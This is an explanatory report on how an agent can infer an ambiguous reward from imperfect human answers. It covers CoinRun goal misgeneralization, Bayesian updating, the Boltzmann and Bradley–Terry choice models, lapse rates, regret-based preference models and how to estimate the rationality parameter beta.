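# Learning from noisy, contradictory and undecided human answers when a reward is ambiguous

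## Why an agent asks about its reward, and how answers go wrong

Reward disambiguation means asking people questions to find out which of several reward functions they had in mind. A reward function assigns a number to what an agent does, and in reinforcement learning the agent practises until its behaviour earns high numbers. The training data often fit more than one reward function. These candidate rewards agree on everything the agent has met so far but may disagree on what it meets next. Choosing between them is necessary only when they disagree, and someone who knows what the task was for is then an obvious person to ask.

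People sometimes click the wrong button, contradict what they said last week, or say that they cannot tell. In some cases they cannot tell because nothing they value decides the question. An agent that treats every reply as correct will learn the wrong reward from some of them. But treating every odd reply as noise would make it miss the questions that have no settled answer.

### The coin and the right-hand end

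The usual small example of an ambiguous reward is CoinRun, a two-dimensional platform game. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe et al., 2018) introduced it to measure how well trained agents cope with unfamiliar levels. The agent starts at the far left and is rewarded only for reaching a single coin at the far right, with fixed and moving obstacles in between. Reaching the coin and reaching the right end earn the same reward on every such level, so the agent cannot learn which one is the goal, no matter how many of these levels it plays.

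Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels of this kind and then moved the coin to random places the character could reach. The agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the one its trainers rewarded.

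"Reach the right end" is itself a loose description of what the agent does. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, so "keep moving right" fits its behaviour better than "get to the wall". But a separate component of the agent, which estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. So even for this toy game, considering only two candidates is a simplification.

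Some ambiguity about rewards is harmless. Doubling every reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged, so no one needs to ask about it. Langosco and colleagues compare the CoinRun case to a more troublesome kind of ambiguity, which also arises when inferring a person's reward from their behaviour. The observed behaviour is optimal under two rewards that call for different behaviour in some other situations.

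More varied training helps. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agents' choice of goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Rohin Shah and colleagues replicated the original failure and found that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level handled coins placed anywhere.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason why the share of such levels matters. It calls a level distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the wrong goal scores much lower than the best possible on the true goal. If total reward per level lies between 0 and 1, and a share α of the training levels is distinguishing, a policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere loses at most α on average. Real training stops short of perfection, say within ε of the best possible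 score, so if α is no larger than ε, that policy can count as good enough. The proposed remedy is to select training levels on which the agent falls furthest short of optimal play. In theory this rules out the failure, but in the paper's grid-world experiments it made the failure less common without always removing it.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a reliable reward signal on the distinguishing levels. Somebody must therefore have already decided what earns reward when the coin is not at the right end. The programmers did this for CoinRun, but where nobody has, extra training levels cannot show which behavior should be rewarded.

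### Generating candidates and choosing among them

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the company Aligned AI, treats the moved coin as one instance of a much more general problem. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer he co-wrote, calls this problem model splintering, which happens when conditions change so much that definitions and concepts stop being valid. It can happen to a reward function as it can to any other concept. The primer illustrates it with the definition of death. People once defined death as the heart stopping, which worked because the other features of death accompanied it. Then doctors learned to stop and restart a heart, and a police AI with the old definition would arrest transplant surgeons. The response is concept extrapolation, which means extending the concept to the new conditions while keeping as much of its meaning as possible.

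Armstrong divides concept extrapolation into two stages. The learner first generates the possible extensions and then chooses among them.

The generating stage is harder than the coin example suggests. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong describes a set of images in which a zero above a zero is labelled "zero" and a one above a one is labelled "one". A person sees two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but every stroke of every digit would sort the images equally well, so the data support hundreds of rules. Which rules deserve attention depends on what the learner sees next. If it sees many images of a zero above a one, it should ask whether the top or the bottom digit determines the label. The choosing stage is limited to the list of rewards generated this way, so no human answer can select the intended reward if it is missing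 from that list.

*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) tested both stages on the game. The agent trained on ordinary levels, then explored 50 levels with the coin moved, where it received no reward information. An algorithm compared the new images with the old ones and produced two hypotheses about the reward, corresponding to the right end and the coin. The agent could then show a human overseer one typical high-scoring image for each hypothesis, and the overseer's choice, a single bit of information, would determine the reward.

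After further training on the coin hypothesis, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of 50,000 test levels. A conventionally trained agent got it in 59.13%, little better than the 55.50% of a crude script that keeps moving and jumping to the right. A fourth agent, which maximised the average of the two hypotheses without using the human's choice, got it in 65.42%. On these figures, the human's answer added about six percentage points, roughly half of the gain over the conventional agent.

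The company that owns the proprietary algorithm tested it on only one game. More importantly for this report, Armstrong and colleagues take the overseer's choice as given. The human in their set-up selects the correct image once and is not asked again.

### Bayes' rule over candidate rewards

Dropping that assumption requires a rule for how far an answer should move the agent's beliefs. Bayes' rule does this. The new probability of a candidate reward is proportional to its old probability multiplied by the probability that the person would give this answer if that candidate were the right one. With R for a candidate and a for the answer:

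P(R | a) = P(a | R) × P(R) / Σ P(a | R′) × P(R′)

The sum in the denominator runs over all the candidates R′ and makes the new probabilities add up to 1. P(R) is the prior, the probability of R before the answer came in. P(a | R) is the answer model, an assumption about how people answer questions.

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) applies the rule to an imaginary shopper, Alice, whose software agent buys her flights. She likes low prices, would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and would pay $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She adjusts the agent's reward function until it picks the right flight from a training set. The agent never wrongly picks an overnight flight from that set, so she doesn't notice that she forgot to penalise them. On the next set of flights, the agent buys her an overnight flight. Under the paper's method, the agent asks her to choose between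 two reward functions, one that leads to a cheap overnight flight and one that leads to a more expensive daytime flight. When she chooses the second, the agent raises the probability of every candidate reward function that penalises overnight flights heavily.

In their experiments, this kind of questioning did much better than inferring the reward from a single finished design. But the answers came from simulated users that followed the same answer model the learner assumed. The experiments therefore show that the method works when the answer model is correct, but they did not test how well any such model describes people.

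The rule also applies when the agent has not asked an explicit question. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) argue in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that demonstrations, comparisons, and even pushing a robot away or switching it off can count as choices that are evidence about the reward.

For the arithmetic a smaller case is enough. Take a CoinRun level with the coin in the middle and two short clips of play. In clip A the character takes the coin and stops. In clip B it runs past the coin to the right end. The agent has two candidate rewards and no reason to favour either:

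| Candidate reward | Clip A | Clip B | Prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| "coin" | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| "right end" | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The agent asks a person which clip is better. Assume first that people never err, so that they always pick the clip with the higher reward. Then P(A | coin) = 1 and P(A | right end) = 0. If the reply is "A", the new probability of "coin" is

1 × 0.5 / (1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5) = 1

and the probability of "right end" is 0. One reply has eliminated a candidate.

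Now the agent asks again, and this time the reply is "B". For "coin", the rule multiplies the current probability, 1, by P(B | coin), which is 0. For "right end", it multiplies 0 by 1. Both products are 0, which rules out both candidates and makes the denominator 0, so the rule gives no result. Under the answer model, this sequence of replies was impossible. Later replies cannot fix this, because multiplying 0 by anything gives 0.

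That breakdown at least shows that something is wrong, so it is worse if the agent asks only once. If a person who wants the coin clicks the wrong clip one time in twenty, the agent has a one-in-twenty chance of becoming completely certain that the goal was to reach the right end, and nothing in its calculations shows the error.

An answer model that allows for mistakes avoids this problem. The most common such model, the Boltzmann formula, makes mistakes rarer as the gap in reward grows. Suppose people pick the better clip nine times in ten. The reply "A" then raises the probability of "coin" from 0.5 to 0.9, and a contrary "B" returns it to 0.5, without ruling out either candidate. But the agent also started at 0.5, so it can't tell from this number alone whether a person made one mistake, has no view, or has not been asked yet.

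### What can lie behind a bad answer

A wrong or unhelpful reply can come about in at least seven ways, and they call for different treatment. Here they are for the two clips, with the coin as the intended goal in the first two rows:

| What happened | With clips A and B | What the agent records |
|---|---|---|
| Random slip | The person wants the coin and clicks B by accident | "B" |
| Self-contradiction | The person picks A, then sees the same clips a week later and picks B | "A", then "B" |
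| Tie | The person finds the two clips equally good | "About equal", or an arbitrary "A" or "B" if the form has no such option |
| Ignorance | The person cannot see whether the character touched the coin | "I don't know", or a guess |
| Refusal | The person is bored, or objects to the question, and skips it | No answer |
| Disagreement between people | One tester cares about coins, another about finishing levels | "A" from one, "B" from the other |
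| Nothing settles the case | Whoever set the task never had a view on coins in mid-level, and nothing else they value decides it | Any of the above |

The right-hand column shows the difficulty. A form that offers only "A" and "B" records most of these cases as one of the same two letters. If the agent stores replies without recording who gave them, two people who disagree look like one person who contradicts herself. Yet the sensible next step differs from row to row. Asking again tends to average out random slips. It doesn't help someone who could not see the coin, who needs a better clip. It also doesn't help when two testers want different things, since each will repeat their earlier reply.

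The clips differ by a full point under both candidate rewards, so a sincere answer of "about equal" fits neither well and may mean that the list of candidates is incomplete.

Even a careful person can give a poor answer if the question is hard. Mindermann and colleagues note that when two reward functions lead to very different kinds of mediocre behaviour, it can be hard to say which is better, because some differences favour one and some favour the other.

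CoinRun cannot provide a real example of the last row. Its programmers specified that only the coin gives reward, so the question about the clips has a correct answer, and a tester who says "B" is wrong about the intended reward. The game is therefore convenient for checking whether a learner recovers the intended reward, but it is a poor guide to cases where no intention exists.

Armstrong expects such cases. In the AXRP interview he says that when an old model breaks down, some of its concepts have a single natural successor and others have several. The everyday notion of temperature has one successor in physics, which defines it through energy and entropy, and another in the study of how heat and cold feel. He also finds it unsurprising that people's values contain large contradictions when someone tries to formalise or extend them. He has said elsewhere that he works mainly on the generating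 stage partly because there may be no unambiguous choice to make at the choosing stage. His example is the question of what the right extrapolation of "liberty" would be. Two careful people could answer that differently, and a third could decline to answer, without any of them having made a mistake.

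## Turning a choice into evidence with the Boltzmann model

Most research on learning rewards from human choices uses the Boltzmann formula as its answer model. For a choice between two clips, the formula is

P(A | R) = exp(β × R(A)) / [exp(β × R(A)) + exp(β × R(B))]

Here R(A) is the reward that candidate R gives to clip A, and β (beta) sets how reliably the person picks the better clip. When β is 0, each clip has a probability of one half, whatever the rewards. As β grows, the probability of picking the better clip approaches 1. Someone who chooses this way is Boltzmann-rational. With more than two options, the denominator has one term for each:

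P(i | R) = exp(β × R(i)) / Σ exp(β × R(j))

Dividing the top and bottom of the two-option formula by exp(β × R(A)) gives a more convenient version:

P(A | R) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × [R(A) − R(B)]))

The choice probabilities depend only on the difference in reward between the two clips, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β. A value of β can therefore be interpreted only relative to a reward scale, which in the coin example runs from 0 to 1.

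### Where the formula comes from

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace the two-option version to Ernst Zermelo. In 1929 he gave each competitor a "playing strength" and set its chance of winning at its own strength divided by the sum of both strengths. Bradley and Terry formalised the model in 1952, and it is now usually named after them. Writing each strength as the exponential of a utility gives the formula above.

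The version for many options goes back to the psychologist R. Duncan Luce's 1959 choice axiom, which says that the relative probability of picking one option over another doesn't depend on the other options available. As Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) explain in *LESS is More*, the formula combines this axiom, which makes an option's probability proportional to its desirability, with a further assumption that desirability is the exponential of reward. The result is the Luce–Shepard choice rule.

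The same formula follows from a simple model of how a person chooses. Suppose the person scores each option as β times its reward plus a random error, and picks the option with the highest score. The errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. The chance that a Gumbel error is at most x is exp(−exp(−x)), and the density at x is exp(−x) × exp(−exp(−x)).

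Write v(i) for β × R(i). Option i wins with a score of s if its own error equals s − v(i) and every other option j has an error below s − v(j). Multiplying these together and integrating over all possible scores s gives

P(i) = ∫ exp(−(s − v(i))) × exp(−Σ exp(−(s − v(j)))) ds

The sum covers all the options, including i, because the density of i's own error supplies the missing term. Now take exp(v(i)) outside the integral and write S for Σ exp(v(j)):

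P(i) = exp(v(i)) × ∫ exp(−s) × exp(−S × exp(−s)) ds

Substituting t = exp(−s) turns the integral into ∫ exp(−S × t) dt from 0 to infinity, which equals 1/S. So P(i) = exp(v(i)) / S, which is the Boltzmann formula. Fang and colleagues credit this link to a 1977 paper by Yellott.

Nothing in psychology favors the Gumbel distribution over other distributions. If the errors are normally distributed instead, paired choices follow the Thurstone–Mosteller model, which gives similar probabilities except when the gap in reward is large.

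### What one answer about the coin is worth

In the running example, "coin" gives clip A a reward of 1 and clip B a reward of 0, and "right end" reverses them. With β = 2,

P(A | coin) = e² / (e² + 1) = 7.389 / 8.389 = 0.881

P(A | right end) = 1 / (1 + e²) = 0.119

The answer "A" is therefore 7.4 times as probable under "coin" as under "right end". An agent that started with even odds now has odds of 7.4 to 1 for "coin", a probability of 0.881. A second "A" multiplies the odds by 7.4 again, to about 55 to 1, while a "B" divides them by 7.4. The person who picks the better clip nine times in ten has a β of about 2.2, the natural logarithm of 9.

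An answer is weaker evidence when the candidate rewards differ less on the clips being compared. If "coin" gave one clip a reward 0.1 higher than another and "right end" gave it a reward 0.1 lower, a single answer would give odds of only 1.2 to 1. People often pick the worse of two clips when they see little difference between them, so the agent should learn little from their choice.

### Lapses put a limit on a single answer

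In the plain Boltzmann model, people almost never make mistakes on easy questions. With β = 10, a person who wants the coin would click clip B about once in 22,000 tries. Real people click the wrong button more often than that, even when the right answer is obvious.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. Contractors compared pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and typically took three to five seconds to answer. The researchers fitted a neural network whose rewards, summed over each clip and put through the Boltzmann formula, made those choices as probable as possible. They also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, reasoning that human raters have a constant probability of error that does not shrink to zero however large the difference in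 reward.

This fixed share of random answers is the lapse rate. With λ for the lapse rate and two options,

P(A | R) = (1 − λ) × [Boltzmann probability of A] + λ / 2

With β = 2 and λ = 0.1, the probability of "A" is 0.9 × 0.881 + 0.05 = 0.843 under "coin" and 0.157 under "right end". The odds from one answer fall from 7.4 to 5.4. Lapses matter far more when β is large:

| β | Odds for "coin" from one "A", no lapses | The same with a 10% lapse rate |
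|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 2.4 to 1 |
| 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 5.4 to 1 |
| 5 | 148 to 1 | 16.8 to 1 |
| 10 | about 22,000 to 1 | 19.0 to 1 |
| Infinite | No limit | 19 to 1 |

The right-hand column stops at 19 because the model assumes that people answer at random 10% of the time, and half of those random answers are wrong. Even the most reliable person therefore gives the wrong answer 5% of the time, which limits the odds to 0.95 / 0.05, or (2 − λ) / λ for a lapse rate of λ. A lapse rate of 2% would raise the limit to 99 to 1, and one of 20% would lower it to 9 to 1. The limit applies to each answer separately, so two answers of "A" can together give odds of up to 361 to 1 if the lapses are independent.

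Without a lapse rate, one slip on an easy question can outweigh several careful answers to harder ones. Suppose β = 10 and a person who wants the coin clicks B by accident. The agent now has odds of 22,000 to 1 for "right end". It then asks about other pairs of clips, on which the two candidates disagree by only 0.2 in each direction. Each correct answer gives odds of 7.4 to 1 for "coin", so the person needs five in a row to bring the agent back to even odds. With a 10% lapse rate, the slip gives only 19 to 1 for "right end" and each correct answer gives 5.4 to 1 for "coin", so two correct answers put "coin" ahead again.

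### What the formula requires of people

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four assumptions behind the Bradley–Terry model: preferences are transitive, a single number per option determines them, only the difference between two such numbers affects the choice, and answers about different pairs are independent. It adds that real data often violate these assumptions.

The first three together imply that if people prefer clip A to clip B by 2 to 1 and clip B to clip C by 3 to 1, they prefer A to C by 6 to 1. With ten clips, the formula has only nine free numbers to match the choice probabilities of 45 pairs. Fang and colleagues give rock–paper–scissors as a case where the formula fails, because no set of scores can make each option beat one rival and lose to the other. A person who compares clips on safety, speed and style might produce such a cycle if a different consideration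 decides each pair.

An agent can multiply the odds from separate answers if the answers are independent. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, explicitly assume that, given the reward function, one answer carries no information about another. In the Gumbel-error account, this means that the person draws fresh errors for every question. If someone misreads the screen the same way twice, the assumption fails and the agent counts one misreading as two pieces of evidence.

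The formula also assumes that people are Boltzmann-rational, which means they know the exact reward of every option and err only when choosing between them. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, acknowledge that this leaves out bounded rationality, the limits on what people can work out. A viewer who chooses wrongly because they can't tell whether a jump will succeed makes a different kind of mistake from one whose finger slips.

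A good fit to the formula does not show that people meet these conditions. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) proves that comparisons fit a Bradley–Terry model exactly whenever the preferred item and the rejected item are statistically independent. A company can arrange this by taking one item from a "good" generator and the other from a "bad" one. The score that fits such data is the logarithm of how many times more often the good generator produces an item than the bad one does. No person has chosen anything, so the fit cannot be evidence about human error. Testing whether the model describes people requires experiments in which people choose and the experimenter has some independent knowledge or control of the rewards.

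### Summed reward or regret

When a clip shows only part of a task, it isn't obvious what R(A) should stand for. Christiano and colleagues add up the reward that the agent collects during the clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people also care about the situation the agent is in when the clip ends. In one of their two example clips, a fast car heads for a brick wall and the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, the car starts about to crash but escapes with only a scrape. Summed reward favours the first clip, because only the second contains a collision. Knox and colleagues suspect that most people would prefer the second.

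They propose that people compare regret instead, meaning the reward that the choices in a clip gave up relative to the best possible play. When actions have predictable results,

regret = V(start) − [reward collected in the clip + V(end)]

where V is the most reward that an agent could still collect from a given position. Perfect play has a regret of zero. The Boltzmann formula stays as it was, except that minus the regret takes the place of the reward.

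This substitution can change how strongly an answer about the coin favors one reward over the other. Suppose that taking the coin ends the level, reaching the right end does not, and delay is not penalized. Under "coin", clip A has no regret, and neither does clip B, because the character could still turn back for the coin, so the two answers are equally likely. Under "right end", clip A has a regret of 1, because the level ended before the character got there. With β = 2, the answer "A" has a probability of 0.5 under "coin" and 0.119 under "right end", which gives odds of 4.2 to 1 in favor of "coin" instead of 7.4 to 1. If reaching the right end also ends the level, the two models agree again. Knox and colleagues note that the models agree whenever both clips start from the same position and run to the end of a task with predictable results.

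To find out which model fits people better, the researchers hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge clips of a delivery van on a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 points and hitting a sheep lost 50. Each ordinary step took away one or two points, depending on the road surface. A roadblock took away another point, and a coin added one. The workers first learned these rules by driving the van themselves, with the points shown as dollars. Each then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 people.

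They scored each model by its average log loss on held-out answers, where lower is better. Guessing scored 0.69, summed reward 0.62 and regret 0.57. They fitted the reward scale separately for each model, so regret did not have a lower loss merely because its scale happened to suit the data. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people still tended to prefer the clip that left the van better placed.

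Both models score modestly. A log loss of 0.57 means that the better model typically gave the actual answer a probability of about 0.57, compared with 0.54 for summed reward and 0.50 for guessing. Part of the loss is unavoidable, because the researchers counted a "same" answer as half a vote for each clip. Even so, the better model left much of what people chose unexplained.

The choice of model mattered most when answers were scarce. Knox and colleagues split the answers into training sets of different sizes and learned a reward from each. With about 180 answers or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving. With about 18 to 90, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often. The researchers had also collected a second batch of comparisons solely to improve the summed-reward model. Without that batch, it produced policies worse than driving at random.

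A more basic problem for reward disambiguation is that an agent using summed reward cannot tell some candidates apart, however many answers it collects. Suppose one candidate subtracts a point for each step until the agent reaches a goal, and another adds a point instead. The best agent goes straight to the goal under the first candidate and avoids it forever under the second. But when two clips are equally long, switching candidates changes both sums by the same amount, so every answer has the same probability under both candidates. Using regret does separate them, because different moves are best under each candidate.

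Knox and colleagues also show that when people compare outcomes by summed reward, an agent sometimes can't learn the reward unless they make mistakes. In their example, a gamble has an even chance of winning some points or losing 10, and the safe alternative is worth 0. The gamble is worth taking if the win is 11 points but not if it is 9. Someone who never errs ranks the win above the safe result and the safe result above the loss in either case, so their answers don't show whether the gamble is worth taking. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 0.1 would prefer the win to the safe result 75% of the time if the win were 11 points and 71% of the time if it were 9. The agent can therefore infer the size of the reward from the error rate, but it will get the size wrong if it assumes the wrong pattern of errors.

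To use regret, the learner has to work out the best possible play under every candidate reward, a calculation that Knox and colleagues had to approximate. The model also requires people to recognise good play when they see it, and to prefer a sound decision with an unlucky result to a lucky blunder. Recognising good play was fairly hard in the delivery task, which the researchers designed so that people could easily spot bad behaviour but often could not identify the best move. But this was a single small task, and the experimenters had just taught the workers the rewards, whereas people who answer questions about an ambiguous reward have had no such lesson.

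### What near-duplicate options do

In a well-known counterexample to Luce's axiom, a traveller is equally likely to drive or to take a red bus. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its colour. The formula now gives each of the three options a probability of one third, so the predicted chance of driving falls from a half to a third, even though the colour of a bus should not affect whether the traveller drives.

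Bobu and colleagues argue that this matters for robots, which often treat a person's movement as a choice among all the movements the person could have made, many of them nearly identical. To test the point, they showed people a simple map with an obstacle between the start and the goal. One group saw a route around the left side, an equally long route around the right, and a bad route through the obstacle that served as an attention check. In this group, 47.5% chose the left route. A second group saw the same map with two more routes on the right, both very similar to the original right-hand route.

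If the extra routes counted as separate options, as the Boltzmann formula requires, the share choosing the left should have dropped to 23%. If people treated the three routes on the right as one option, it should have stayed at 47.5%. In the study, 15 of the 37 people in that group (41%) chose the left, which differs significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the alternative. With so few people, duplicates could still have a smaller effect than the formula predicts, and the authors describe the choices in their study as simplistic.

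LESS, an alternative model, divides the weight of each option by a measure of how many similar options surround it. The coin example shows how duplicates distort the evidence under the Boltzmann model. Suppose the agent offers three clips: A, B, and a near-copy of B in which the character also runs past the coin to the right end. With β = 2, the Boltzmann formula gives A a probability of 0.787 under "coin" and 0.063 under "right end", so choosing A gives odds of 12.4 to 1 for "coin". Choosing B gives only 4.4 to 1 for "right end". If people treat the two B clips as one option, either choice should give the same 7.4 to 1 as before, so the agent learns too much from a choice of A and too little from a choice of B.

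Bobu and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated people who chose according to LESS. Boltzmann inference did better when the simulated people followed the Boltzmann formula instead, so LESS improves on it only to the extent that people behave as LESS predicts. Tests with a robot arm and 12 volunteers gave mixed results. For single demonstrations, LESS often gave more consistent results when the robot compared the demonstration with only a small sample of alternatives. When the researchers pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, the Boltzmann model was more consistent at the smallest sample size.

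An agent that shows only two clips at a time avoids this problem, because there is no third option to duplicate. The objection applies mainly to questions with more options and to demonstrations, where the programmer chooses the alternatives.

### Why researchers keep using it

Fang and colleagues say Luce's axiom is still used, despite the bus counterexample, because it is mathematically tractable. With two options and no lapses, learning a reward that is a weighted sum of known features amounts to logistic regression, a standard statistical method. When two candidate rewards favor opposite options by equal amounts, each answer raises or lowers the log odds between them by a fixed amount. The model also assumes little beyond the data, because it leaves the outcomes of comparisons as uncertain as possible for a given set of average scores.

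A second defence is that small departures from the model do limited damage. A lemma that Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues use for a person who is still learning what they like partly supports this. If that person's estimate of each reward is off by at most d, the probability of any choice changes by at most β × d / 2. Suppose a person who wants the coin values clip A at 0.9 and clip B at 0.1, while the agent assumes 1 and 0. With β = 2, the chance that they pick A falls from 0.881 to 0.832, a change of 0.049, and the bound is 0.1.

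Errors in the evidence accumulate, however. If the true gap is 0.8 under both candidates, in opposite directions, each "A" should multiply the odds by 5.0, but the agent multiplies them by 7.4. After ten such answers, the agent's odds are about 55 times too high, although it still favours the right candidate.

That protection disappears when people compare clips by something the formula leaves out. Suppose someone who thinks hitting the wall is bad answers the question about the car by picking the clip with the scrape, because the car in the other clip is about to crash. The agent adds up the rewards in each clip and considers two candidate rewards, one that subtracts a point for touching the wall and one that adds a point. If the clips are otherwise equal, this sincere answer gives odds of 7.4 to 1 that touching the wall is good. Asking again makes the error worse, because each further answer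 like this multiplies the odds by 7.4. Allowing for a 10% lapse rate lowers the factor to 5.4, but the agent still moves towards the wrong reward.

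## Setting the noise level

An agent that uses the Boltzmann formula needs a value for β before it can turn an answer into odds, and it can't learn that value from choices alone. Doubling β has the same effect as doubling every reward, so no number of answers can distinguish a person with β = 2 who sees a reward gap of 1 between two clips from a person with β = 4 who sees a gap of 0.5.

A wrong β is sometimes harmless. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that multiplying a reward by a positive constant does not change how it ranks policies (rules for choosing actions). A learner can therefore pick any positive β and rescale the rewards to fit. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that a learner with the wrong β still recovers the right order of policies, provided the person is Boltzmann-rational.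 But this result assumes unlimited data. An agent that has to choose between "coin" and "right end" after a handful of answers is comparing candidate rewards of fixed size, which cannot be rescaled to make up for a wrong β, so the error changes the odds it gives each candidate.

### Questions with a known answer

One way to measure β is to ask control questions, on which all the candidates agree. In clip C the coin lies at the right-hand end and the character takes it. In clip D the character falls into a pit at the start. Both candidates give C a reward of 1 and D a reward of 0, so both predict that the person picks C with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−β)). If a share p of the answers is correct, then

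β = ln[p / (1 − p)]

A person who gets 88 of 100 control questions right has an estimated β of 2.0. With fewer questions the estimate is rough. Someone who gets 18 of 20 right has an estimated β of 2.2, but the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy runs from about 70% to 97%, which corresponds to a β between 0.8 and 3.6. For 20 out of 20 the formula gives an infinite β, and the agent again treats every answer as infallible. A prior avoids this. If the agent starts by treating every level of accuracy as equally likely, 20 correct answers out of 20 give an expected accuracy of 21/22 and a β of about 3.0.

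The gap has to be the same size under every candidate, as well as in the same direction. If "coin" gave clip C two points and "right end" gave it one, the same 88% would imply a β of 1 under "coin" and 2 under "right end".

Control questions that all have the same gap also can't separate β from the lapse rate. The 88% could come from someone with β = 2 who never lapses, or from someone who answers at random 24% of the time and is otherwise always right. On a pair of clips that differ by only 0.2, the first would be right 60% of the time and the second still 88%, so the controls need hard questions as well as easy ones. A fall into a pit is also easier to see than a character brushing past a coin, so a β measured only on pits will probably be too high for the questions that matter.

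Alternatively, the experimenter can tell people what the reward is and ask them to answer accordingly, as Knox and colleagues did with their delivery van. The experimenter could then measure errors on clips A and B themselves by telling a tester that only coins count. However, applying a given rule may be easier or harder than working out what one wants, so the resulting β may not describe answers based on people's own preferences.

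If the candidates have a fixed scale, the agent can also estimate β from the ordinary answers by putting a joint prior on β and the reward. Suppose it starts with β = 1 and β = 4 equally likely, and "coin" and "right end" equally likely, then gets seven "A" answers and three "B" answers. A person with β = 4 would very rarely make three mistakes in ten, so this split is about 420 times as probable if β is 1. The resulting odds are about 55 to 1 for "coin". If the agent had assumed β = 4, the same ten answers would have given odds of nearly nine million to 1. But this method works only because the gap is fixed at 1. If the agent also allowed candidates with a quarter of the gap, β = 4 would fit the answers as well as β = 1 does.

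### What a wrong beta costs

Suppose the true β is 2 but the agent assumes 4. About 12% of the answers are wrong, and the agent treats each of these as 55 to 1 evidence for the wrong candidate instead of 7.4 to 1. Whichever of the two mirror-image candidates has more answers in its favour still leads, but the agent becomes overconfident and may stop asking too soon.

The table shows what happens if the agent stops once the odds reach 50 to 1 either way. The true β is 2 throughout, and the person's errors are independent.

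| Assumed β | Odds from one answer | Lead needed, in answers | Average number of questions | Final choice wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 to 1 | 8 | 10.5 | less than 0.0001% |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 4 | 5.2 | 0.03% |
| 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 1.8% |
| 4 | 55 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 11.9% |

In every row the agent stops at odds of 55 to 1, which it calculates as a 1.8% chance of being wrong. With β = 4 the real chance is more than six times that. Halving β instead adds between two and three questions and makes the final choice more likely to be right than the agent calculates. A lapse rate gives some protection against setting β too high. With β = 4 and a 10% lapse rate, one answer gives odds of only 14 to 1, so the agent again waits for a lead of two.

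A wrong β can also reverse the agent's conclusion when it combines different kinds of feedback. Suppose a person who wants the coin compares clips with β = 2 but demonstrates the task with an awkward controller, which lowers their β to 0.5. They overshoot the coin in two demonstrations and then pick clip A over clip B. For simplicity, we can treat each demonstration as a choice of B over A. If the agent uses β = 2 for everything, the two demonstrations outweigh the comparison, and the odds are 7.4 to 1 for "right end". With the correct values, the odds are 2.7 to 1 for "coin".

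### Fitting beta for each kind of feedback

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested whether such differences matter in practice. They note that earlier work usually left β at 1 or used one fixed value for every kind of feedback. Their simulated people moved around a ten-by-ten grid of coloured tiles, and the reward depended on the colours. These simulated people gave demonstrations, compared two paths, or chose when to stop a moving robot.

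The learner first estimated β for each kind of feedback from four known rewards, with five pieces of feedback on each. It then used that estimate to infer an unknown reward from five more pieces of feedback. Ghosal and colleagues compared the regret from using the estimated β, a default β of 1 and the true β. Regret here is 0 if the agent does as well as it would with the true reward and 1 if it does no better than acting at random.

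When the simulated people were very noisy, the fitted β did much better than the default and about as well as the true value. When the people were more reliable than the default assumed, using the default hardly increased regret. It did increase the error in the learned reward values, but that error doesn't always change which path is best. Based on these results, Ghosal and colleagues advise erring toward a low β when no good estimate is available.

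They also give a theoretical argument for that advice. A wrong answer makes the true reward look exponentially less likely as the assumed β grows, whereas if people never err, the true reward fits their answers best at any β. The second claim holds for "coin" and "right end" but not in general, because a candidate that gave clip A three points instead of one would make the answer "A" even more probable. The simulations therefore support the advice better than the proof does.

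A fitted β also helped with some people who were not Boltzmann-rational. In one test, the simulated people gave too much weight both to immediate rewards and to the most intense moments of a path. Regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the fitted one, and 0.05 with a correct model of both biases. Fitting β did not help with people who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. Under some biases, all the candidate rewards fit the behaviour about equally well, so no value of β could identify the right one.

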